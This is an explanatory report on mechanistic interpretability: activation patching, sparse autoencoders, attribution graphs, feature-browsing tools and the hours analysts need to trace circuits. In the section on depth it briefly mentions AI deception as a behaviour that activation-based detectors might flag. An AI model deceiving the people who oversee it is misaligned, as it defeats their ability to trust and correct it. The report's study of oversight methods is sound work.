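# Can people exploring neural networks by hand keep up with frontier AI models?

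## What does it mean to explore a neural network by hand, and what would it mean for that to scale?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit the training data. Engineers choose the procedure but do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and nobody can simply read those rules off the weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover these rules. Its mechanistic branch studies the calculations inside the network as well as the inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that branch, describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

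Much of the early work was manual. Researchers inspected neurons in small text models one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. People still explore networks this way, with better tools, while other researchers now use language models to inspect them. Whether the manual approach can keep up matters most for frontier models, which are the most capable of their time and whose weights outsiders usually cannot inspect.

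### What there is to look at

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. The running vector at a token's position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the value that part of the network outputs for a given input, which is a single number for a neuron and a vector for a layer.

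In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each earlier token and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron multiplies the incoming vector *h* by its own weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a function σ that turns negative numbers into zero:

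*a* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation. The MLP multiplies it by a fixed output vector belonging to that neuron and adds the product to the residual stream. A neuron with zero activation therefore contributes nothing, and one with a large activation pushes the stream hard in one particular direction. (Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two such terms together, so their activations can be strongly negative as well.)

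*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a small, made-up example of the parts working together. A model reads "Nobel Peace" and completes it with "Prize", using only one attention head and one neuron. The attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". The neuron, in the next layer, activates strongly only when information about both words is present at that position, and its output raises the score of "Prize".

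That head and that neuron, with the connections between them, form a circuit, which is a set of connected units that carry out one task. Real circuits are messier. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that it took roughly a hundred MLP neurons to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. The paper also studied a task that asks for the capital of the state containing a given city. It found small groups of neurons for separate steps of the reasoning, such as getting from the city to its state, and showed that adjusting them could change the answer.

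### Testing a guess by swapping values

A component may carry information that the model never uses, so a circuit drawn from observation alone is only a guess. The basic causal test is activation patching, which uses two similar prompts with different answers. For example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt to see the ordinary answer. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites one activation with the saved value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation held enough of the difference between the landmarks to change the output.

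The choice of prompts determines which parts of the network this method finds. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, swapping values between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre finds the parts that deal with the landmark. Swapping between an English and an Italian sentence about the Colosseum finds the parts that deal with language. Swapping between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds the parts that select which fact to retrieve. A component that behaves the same way in both prompts will not show up, however important it is.

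The direction of the swap matters too. Suppose a researcher runs the Nobel model on random words and pastes in values from the normal run, one at a time. Only the neuron restores "Prize", because the copied "Nobel" has no effect without "Peace" beside it. If the researcher instead runs the normal prompt and pastes in values from the random words, replacing the value at the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion. The first test shows which values are sufficient for a behaviour and the second shows which are necessary, so an analyst who runs only one can miss most of a circuit. Some models also contain backup heads, which become active when a researcher disables the usual ones. In one measurement they made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. This makes an important head look weaker than it is, though the remaining 30 per cent is usually still large enough to notice.

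### Neurons with several jobs

The Nobel neuron is tidy because it was invented. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a small language model and found a neuron in it that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web server requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons make work by hand harder, because an analyst who sees the citations first may write down "citations" and stop looking.

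The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which concerns features, the directions in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept each. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the hypothesis as the idea that a layer with *n* dimensions may represent many more than *n* features. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features along such directions interfere with each other only slightly, and the interference stays manageable as long as few of them are active at once. Any one neuron then takes part in many features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that this packing occurs in small networks they trained on artificial data.

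It is less certain that superposition explains the polysemantic neurons of large language models, and Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off. It faces four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and must guess among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that is on for two situations.

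A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector *x* as a sum of feature directions *d*, each multiplied by a strength *f*:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

There are many more available directions than neurons, but training penalises the sum of the directions' strengths, so only a few are nonzero for any given input. Researchers hope that each direction then corresponds to one concept. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a single-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features, and did most of their detailed analysis on a set of 4,096.

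The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but there were many more of them, and an autoencoder doesn't label them, so someone still has to work out what each one represents. In late 2026, Cammarata disputed the need for autoencoders, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition.

### The loop, and who runs it

In interactive exploration, a person studies a network through a visual or programmable tool and chooses each step based on the last. They form a hunch from what they see, change the input or an internal value, and look again.

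*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that makes the cycle easy to see. The user writes one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum. The tool shows each prompt as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer, and each cell lists the words that the model's internal state at that point most resembles. In one example, the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The user drags this cell onto the Colosseum grid, at the same layer, and the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". So that state contained enough information to produce "Paris", even though "France" topped its list. A natural next step is to test whether the effect holds at an earlier layer or with another landmark.

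Before building the tool, Lincroft and colleagues watched thirteen philosophy graduate students do similar work in a programming notebook. One student was curious about gender stereotypes and gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Hand exploration is good at finding things like this. However, the student did not know how to draw a firm conclusion about the model in general from this result, and another participant produced too many graphs to read.

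Experts have that difficulty too. Specialists in visual analytics, the field that designs interactive displays for reasoning about large data, have long given such displays a limited role. *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models* (Brath, Keim and colleagues, 2023) recommends them for open-ended problems that are hard to state mathematically. An analyst may start from an overview and move to the details, or start from a few cases and widen the view, and may form hypotheses to test later. The paper says that visual tools rarely play a part in confirming a hypothesis with numbers.

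Brath and colleagues also held that automation alone could not do the exploring. Since then, researchers have automated it in two ways. The simpler way is to have a language model label each neuron or feature. A program collects the passages in which the unit is most active, and the language model writes a short description of what they have in common. The procedure is the same for every unit, so it can run through an entire network without anyone deciding where to look. In this basic form, however, it cannot follow up on something odd.

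An interpretability agent is a language model that takes the role of the person exploring a network by hand. It chooses its own experiments, runs them and interprets the results. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used agents to experiment on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. Given these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But a good description of a neuron falls far short of explaining a complicated behaviour, so these results alone don't show that agents have replaced human explorers.

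### Coverage, depth and speed

Asking whether hand exploration "scales" runs together three things that can come apart.

Coverage is the share of a network, or of its behaviour, that somebody has examined. It matters most when a safety team wants to rule something out. Barez and colleagues point out that tests of a model's outputs can confirm that a dangerous capability is present but not that it is absent. This is one of the main reasons to look inside the model. Examining only part of a network has the same weakness. Someone who has read a few hundred of 131,072 features can describe a typical one, and may well have found something alarming, but has little basis for saying that nothing alarming is there.

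Depth means how complex a behaviour an explanation can cover. Most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model chooses a single token, such as "Prize" or "Paris". The behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as deception, can unfold over many tokens, which makes the relevant computation much harder to isolate. Shallow evidence is still useful. A detector that reads a model's activations may flag deceptive reasoning, but researchers need experiments on the model's internals to check whether the flag is a false alarm, and further analysis to learn why the model deceives.

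Speed also matters, because a model may be replaced before the answer arrives. Mechanistic work takes computing power and a good deal of researchers' time. Slow answers would be less of a problem if findings carried over from one model to the next, and to some extent they may. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the view that different models learn similar algorithms, but weaker support for the view that they represent information internally in the same way. An analyst might therefore know roughly how a circuit works but still have to find it again in the new model. An explanation that comes a few months late can still inform the training of a model's successor, but not the developer's decision about whether to release the model.

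Gains in one of these respects often do little for the others. A language model could label every neuron in a network within a useful time without explaining how any of them combine to produce a long answer. Weeks of patching can yield a detailed account of one circuit, but it holds only for the kinds of prompt the researcher tested.

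## What tools do people use to look inside networks, and how do they work?

Researchers built many of the early tools for image models, where they could show part of a network as a picture. One of these tools is feature visualisation, which Chris Olah and two colleagues described in a 2017 article. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make a chosen neuron more active. The resulting image suggests what the neuron responds to, such as fur or wheels. But each image covers only one neuron, and an image classifier has thousands of them.

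The Activation Atlas (2019) put many such pictures on one map. Researchers at Google and OpenAI ran a million photographs through a classifier and took one activation vector from each. A program arranged the vectors so that similar ones were close together, divided the map into a grid, and drew a feature visualisation of the average vector in each cell. Users could zoom in or restrict the map to one class. The researchers noticed something like a baseball among the pictures for great white sharks. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier called it a great white shark.

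Summit (2019), from Georgia Tech, combined the activations from all the training photographs of a class and drew a graph of the parts of the network that mattered most for that class. The graph for the tench, a freshwater fish, included features for hands and people, apparently because many of the photographs showed anglers holding their catch.

For text, LSTMVis worked with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads words in order and keeps a running memory. A user selected a phrase, and the tool found the memory units that stayed active throughout it, then searched for other phrases with the same pattern. BertViz (2019) displayed the attention heads of transformers by drawing lines between tokens, with stronger lines for larger attention weights. The user picked the layer and head. In a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, its developer found a head in GPT-2 that linked "she" to the nurse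 and "he" to the doctor.

It is easy to read too much into attention lines, because a head can give a token a large weight and still pass on little information from it. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) therefore shows each head's estimated contribution beside its attention weights. It starts from one prediction and works backwards through the layers, keeping only the connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold the user sets. Clicking a connection shows which head was mainly responsible for it. Clicking an MLP lists the neurons that contributed most, and clicking a point in the residual stream lists the closest words, much as PatchLens does.

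In one example, a small model was given a prompt about a war that began in 1732 and had to fill in the year it ended. The display showed an MLP in layer 10 raising the scores of numbers above 32. The method is about a hundred times faster than patching components one by one, but it only estimates their contributions, so an analyst would still need patching to confirm them.

### Pages about single features

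Many current tools display the features of a sparse autoencoder or similar network instead of neurons. Neuronpedia is a public website that gives each feature its own page. It also hosts other tools, and its *Interpretability Explorer* lists the Jacobian lens among the newest.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the contents of a Neuronpedia page for Gemma Scope, an open set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia measured every feature's activation on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. It stores sample passages from several levels of activation, along with a short description that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the passages with the strongest activation. A feature for something very rare might hardly activate in a sample of this size.

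Feature pages usually also list the words that the feature makes more or less likely. To find them, a program takes the feature's direction *d* and multiplies it by *W*, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each word:

scores = *W* *d*

This skips whatever the later layers do with the feature, so the list tends to be more informative for features near the end of the network.

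The user mainly looks at the highlighted tokens and works out what they have in common. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that seems to be active at the ends of plural subjects, such as "keys" in a sentence about the keys on a cabinet. The weaker examples are worth checking too, because a feature with a clear theme at high activation often responds to unrelated things at low activation.

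A standard page doesn't suit every model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes making pages for a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. The usual labelling method produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", which fit almost everything the model read. The researchers wrote a new method for Python, which gave more specific labels such as "for loop and its iterable". Negative activations were also meaningful in this model. One neuron was strongly positive for the keyword "for" and strongly negative for the function "sorted", so the new pages show both ends of the activation range side by side.

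### Finding the features for a concept

A feature page is useful once someone has chosen a feature, but people more often start with a concept. Li and colleagues used autoencoders with 16,384 features for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, or 425,984 in total. Their system ConceptViz, presented at the visualisation conference IEEE VIS in 2025, helps a user get from a concept to a few of these features and then test them.

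The user types in a concept, and a language model suggests clearer wording. The system turns the query and every feature's description into vectors, and measures how similar each description is to the query. It then ranks the autoencoders by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 best matches each one contains, and averages the three ranks. When the user picks an autoencoder, its features appear as points on a map, with related descriptions close together and the matches highlighted. The map and the search both depend on the descriptions, so a relevant feature with a bad description is easy to miss.

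A second plot helps catch bad descriptions by plotting how strongly each sample passage activates the feature against how well it matches the description. If the description is good, the passages lie roughly along a diagonal. A passage that activates the feature strongly but matches the description poorly indicates that the description leaves something out.

In one demonstration, a user searched for "plant" and chose a feature in layer 4 whose description mentioned plants and related topics. One passage that lay far from the diagonal used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature apparently responded to the word itself as well as to vegetation.

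The user then tested the feature by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations while the model writes:

*x* → *x* + *αd*

A positive *α* strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Given the start of a sentence about a beautiful garden, the model wrote more about plants when the user strengthened the feature, and more about emotions and the wider environment when the user suppressed it. This is evidence that the feature affects the output, although a handful of completions can't show how consistently.

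A search for "superhero" showed why a user might test several features for one concept. The user found a feature that responded to superheroes' names, then asked for others active on the same tokens. One had no clear theme. Another responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, so the user concluded that it represented characters from entertainment franchises.

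Yan, Liu and colleagues argue in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* that nobody can take in hundreds of thousands of features at once, and that many are of poor quality. Their system, developed at the University of Utah and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, therefore shows only the features whose descriptions are close enough to a concept on a fixed list. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, and another has 1,683 academic subjects. The features came from Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 for each layer.

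The system shows the retrieved features as a flat map and as a graph. The map reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it can separate features that are close in the original space. In one case, it distorted the distance between two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in that space. To build the graph, a program picks some features as centres and draws a ball around each, so that every feature falls inside at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature.

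With these displays, Yan and colleagues saw that features for food and electronic devices were mixed in early layers and more clearly separate in later ones. One node on the border between food and animals contained sugar, honey and bee. In several layers, a search for "fox" brought up features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. A fixed list of concepts makes such comparisons manageable, but it is a poor way to find a concept nobody thought to include.

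### Changing the input

*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM Analyzer, which works on a model's input text. The tool creates counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an input, by removing or replacing pieces of it while keeping the text fluent. The user decides whether the pieces are single words or longer segments. The tool uses the model's responses to score how much each piece matters, and lists the scores in a table with the altered texts.

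Someone studying medical advice, for instance, could remove a patient's age from a question and see whether the answer changes. This can reveal that the model relies on the age, but not how the model uses it. The approach is practical for frontier models because comparing inputs and outputs doesn't in principle require access to the weights. Cheng and colleagues tried the system with people who work with language models, interviewed experts, and concluded that it was usable and effective.

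### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on the way to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the version that most current graph tools use. (Summit's developers had used the same name for their diagrams, but built them differently.)

The first step is to build a replacement model, in which transcoders take the place of the original model's MLPs. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average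 of about 235 were active per token.

Such a replacement only approximates the original model. For a smaller 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time on prompts that the original answered correctly but without great confidence. The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output exactly matches the original's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features work the same way as the model's own neurons.

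Fixing these quantities makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate. If a source feature *s* has activation *a*ₛ, and *w* is the strength of its connection to a target feature *t*, the edge between them has the value

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ *w*

The edges into a feature add up to its input. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, while another feature has activation 3 and a connection of −0.2. The edges are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 3 × −0.2 = −0.6. With no other edges, the "Texas" feature's input is 1.4, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

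A short prompt can produce millions of edges. The number of active features also grows with the length of the text, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used these graphs, traced edges for only the 7,500 most influential features in order to save memory. The next step is to prune the graph. A program takes the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If *M* is the table of these rescaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other is

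*B* = *M* + *M*² + *M*³ + …

Here *M* covers direct connections, *M*² covers paths with two steps, and so on. A path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes their product, 0.2. The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, up to a threshold that the user can change. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still accounts for.

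| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

So a graph that is small enough to read has already lost a noticeable part of the explanation.

A person then labels the remaining features and merges those that play the same role into groups, called supernodes. In another acronym prompt, about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The acronym depended only on the word's first letter, so the researchers grouped them. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none could produce all the groups they needed. They also found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones.

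Labelling and grouping take up much of the analyst's time, about two hours per prompt according to an estimate repeated in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. Later work has tried to reduce this time. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers a simpler interface in which users define clusters and intervene on a whole cluster at once. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to form the groups automatically. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports that a language model found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

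### From Dallas to Austin in the graph explorer

The best-known graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin" when its prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Anyone can now repeat the exercise on a smaller model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* already has a graph of this prompt for Gemma-2-2B, so a newcomer can start without generating one.

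Hanna and colleagues describe the screen's four panes. One shows the whole pruned graph, with the prompt's tokens along the bottom and the possible outputs at the top. When the user clicks on "Austin", another pane lists the nodes that contributed most to it. Clicking on one of these brings up its sample passages in a third pane. If most of them are about Texas, the user can label the feature "Texas". The fourth pane holds the user's own, smaller diagram. According to *circuit-tracer*, the software's page on the Python package index (PyPI), holding Ctrl while clicking adds a node to this diagram, and holding G while clicking merges nodes into a group.

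In the finished diagram that Hanna and colleagues share, the "Texas" group has six features from layers between 4 and 20, all at the word "Dallas". Five features at the word "capital" form another group, and four more, at the last word of the prompt, relate to naming a capital city. The graph suggests that the model combined "Texas" with "capital" to reach "Austin". In a 2025 post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that Gemma-2-2B also has shortcuts that run from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. The model therefore reaches its answer partly by working through Texas and partly by shortcut.

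The graph describes a replacement model, so the user still has to test it on the real one. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) shows how to do this on the same screen. Suppressing the "capital" group changes the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", while suppressing the "Texas" group changes it to "Albany", the capital of New York, as one might expect if this removes the information about the state but not the requirement to name a capital. The user can also search for a California feature that isn't in the graph and add it, which changes the answer to "Sacramento".

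Hanna and colleagues measured a similar swap on a reworded prompt. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10 in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30 per cent. This shows that the features can control the answer, but it tests the graph's detailed predictions only loosely, because the changes were large and the researchers picked the range of layers. In a broader check on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in the graph with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good, but individual edges could still be wrong.

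Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model started the second line, and altering them changed the word at the end of that line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until it needed a rhyme. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

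Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Ameisen and colleagues describe one failure, in which the model refused a malware request containing words with scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so they could not trace what led to the refusal.

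Holding the attention weights fixed causes another kind of failure. When a story about Aunt Sally breaks off after a later "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model looked for the word that had followed "Aunt" before. Lin, Chanin and Hanna describe a newer type of graph, available for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, with extra nodes that explain why attention moves from one position to another.

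### What the user studies measured

Li and colleagues carried out the most fully described user study of these tools. They recruited twelve computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models, including three who had worked on explaining AI. After 20 minutes of training, each student had 20 minutes to find the one feature in Gemma-2-2B most relevant to "negative emotions". The students then spent another 20 minutes exploring a concept of their choice, aiming to find and check at least one feature.

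The students rated ten statements about ConceptViz from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for willingness to use it again. One student said steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything useful. The ratings show that the students liked the system, but Li and colleagues did not report how often the students chose a suitable feature. No comparison group did the same tasks with another tool. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks may not reflect the difficulty of real research.

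The other tools that read a model's internals have even less evidence of this kind.

| Tool | Models studied | How the developers evaluated it |
|---|---|---|
| LM Transparency Tool | Examples on DistilGPT2 and OPT-125m; tested on models of up to 30 billion parameters | Worked examples |
| ConceptViz | Gemma-2-2B | Two worked cases and a study with 12 students |
| Utah system | Gemma-2-2B | Worked examples |
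| circuit-tracer | Examples on Gemma-2-2B; supported models of up to 14 billion parameters at publication | Two case studies |
| Anthropic's graph explorer | An 18-layer test model and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Case studies and tests of the graphs' accuracy |

Getting a tool to run on a larger model is mostly an engineering achievement, and is little evidence that a person can understand what it shows. ConceptViz stayed responsive in tests with a million features, but the students worked with autoencoders of 16,384 features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.

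Claude 3.5 Haiku is the closest of these models to the frontier, but it was Anthropic's lightweight model when it came out in October 2024, and far more capable models have followed. Outsiders can browse the graphs Anthropic published, but they can't trace new prompts without the weights. By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, all for much smaller open models or models users had analysed elsewhere.

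In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues suggest a more demanding test, which is to compare tools by how long researchers take to go from noticing a new behaviour to finding and confirming the correct explanation.

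## How much can one analyst examine?

The main evidence on how much of a network one person can examine is a handful of estimates from people who trace circuits and one careful attempt to score neurons and features by hand. Visual analytics has better experiments on the pace of exploration, but they used other kinds of data. A student's rating of a tool, such as 4.5 out of 5, doesn't measure how much the student could examine in a week.

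### Hours per circuit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that understanding a circuit took "a few hours of human effort", for prompts of only tens of words. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* gives a similar estimate of two hours for an experienced circuit tracer, citing a Neuronpedia podcast. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (August 2026) gives one to two hours for a full annotation. This lower figure doesn't show that people have become faster, because the paper cites 2025 work for it.

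Beginners need much longer. The developer of the probe-prompting method first spent several days printing out activations for the Dallas graph and annotating them by hand.

Even an expert can't read a whole attribution graph in two hours. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features. At a minute each, reading them would take 10 to 83 hours. Analysts instead start from the output, find the most influential nodes and read those. For a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the probe-prompting project worked with 172 selected features. Two hours would allow about 42 seconds for each.

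Many of these hours produce nothing useful. Lindsey and colleagues reported a success rate of about a quarter, though they said it was hard to quantify precisely. If failures take as long as successes, two hours per graph means eight hours per satisfying result. An analyst working 2,000 hours a year would trace 1,000 graphs and get 250 such results. Analysts may improve this rate by abandoning hopeless graphs early, but they also need time to test promising ones on the real model. Even in the successful cases, Lindsey and colleagues think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

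The length of the text is a bigger obstacle. Tracing every token of a 500-token answer with its own graph, at two hours per graph, would take 1,000 hours, or half a working year. Most of those tokens aren't worth graphing, but someone has to choose which to graph. Anthropic noted that modern models reason over thousands of words. It expected to need better methods, and perhaps help from AI, to make sense of the results.

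### Scoring features by hand

Reading one feature is much quicker than tracing a circuit, but the time depends on how thorough the reader is. The most careful published example is a 2023 study of the single-layer, 512-neuron model described earlier. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored a mix of the model's neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which were which.

The rubric covered how confident he was in his explanation of the unit, how well the explanation fitted both the passages that activated the unit and the words that the unit made more likely, and how specific it was. The team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal bands and drew examples from across the range, so that he didn't see only the strongest ones. He scored 412 bands from 162 neurons and features.

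The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median band for a feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn couldn't guess what it represented. This is strong evidence that the features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but Jermyn was the only rater, so it doesn't show how much people would disagree.

The team said the sample was small because the work was labour intensive. The autoencoder they studied most had 4,096 features, of which 168 never activated on 100 million examples and another 292 almost never did. That left 3,636 features, plus 512 neurons, to choose from. Jermyn scored about 4 per cent of this total, and only some of the bands for each feature or neuron.

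Reading only the strongest examples would have been quicker, but it would have made features look more specific than they were. One feature in this model responded to Arabic script. When it was strongly active, 98 per cent of the tokens were in Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25 per cent were.

### What slows people down

Visual analytics researchers have tried to measure exploration itself. The three experiments below show something about how people explore, but none of them studied neural networks, so their rates don't transfer to reading features.

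*An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations* (Saraiya, North and Duca, 2005) defined an insight as a single observation about the data. The researchers gave each of 30 people with biology degrees one of five visualisation tools and one of three sets of gene-activity data, the largest of which covered 1,060 genes. After a 15-minute tutorial, the participants explored the data while thinking aloud, and stopped when they felt they had nothing more to find.

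A manuscript of the same study, *An Evaluation of Microarray Visualization Tools for Biological Insight* by Saraiya et al., reports average session lengths of 28 to 53 minutes, depending on the tool, and 12 to 25 insights per tool. The insight counts appear to be totals for the six people who used each tool. If so, a typical participant had two to four insights. Only seven insights in the study led to a new hypothesis, and experts had about as many insights as novices.

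With two of the tools, people's estimates of how much they had learned kept rising after they had stopped reporting anything new. Saraiya and colleagues suggest that these participants were becoming more confident that they hadn't missed much. That confidence may or may not have been justified, since nobody knew how many insights the data contained. Similarly, an analyst can feel finished with a network without knowing how much there was to find.

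Tools also affect how much people examine. In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* (2014), Liu and Heer tested what happens when a tool responds slightly more slowly. Sixteen people with data analysis experience explored two datasets for up to 30 minutes each, one with 4.5 million check-ins from a location-sharing service and the other with 140 million flight records. For one dataset, the researchers secretly added half a second to each main operation. They varied which dataset had the delay and whether participants explored that dataset first.

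People spent about as long on the slower version but looked at less of the data, and they made observations, generalisations and hypotheses at a lower rate. The delay mattered most for brushing, in which a user moves the pointer over part of one chart to highlight the matching data in the others. Brushing normally took 20 milliseconds, so the extra half-second made it take 26 times as long. Findings that drew on several charts became rarer, but the researchers saw no clear effect on findings from a single chart.

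People who started with the slow version still made fewer observations and generalisations in their second session, when the tool was fast. Yet 15 of the 16 participants believed the delay had not influenced how they worked, and six hadn't noticed a difference in speed. If interpretability researchers react the same way, a slow tool could narrow what they explore without their realising it.

Many operations on a large network take longer than half a second. *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* (Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues, 2017) tested longer waits on 24 students, who explored data about cars, wines and the US census in sessions of up to 12 minutes. In one session the results appeared almost at once. In another the students waited 6 or 12 seconds for each result. In a third, the tool showed a rough result immediately and refined it over the same period.

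| Version of the tool | Insights per minute | Share of possible charts viewed per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate results | 1.48 | 1.55% |
| Rough results, then refined | 1.36 | 1.31% |
| Wait of 6 or 12 seconds | 1.07 | 0.85% |

The difference between the first two versions was small enough to be due to chance, but the wait clearly hurt performance. This favors interpretability tools that show a fast estimate first and the exact patching result later. However, Zgraggen and colleagues did not check whether the insights were correct. One student said the waiting helped them think, though they suspected it also kept them from stumbling on interesting facts. Liu and Heer mention an older experiment in which people solved a sliding-tile puzzle in fewer moves when each move took more effort, apparently because they planned more. A delay may do less harm when the analyst already has a hypothesis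 to test.

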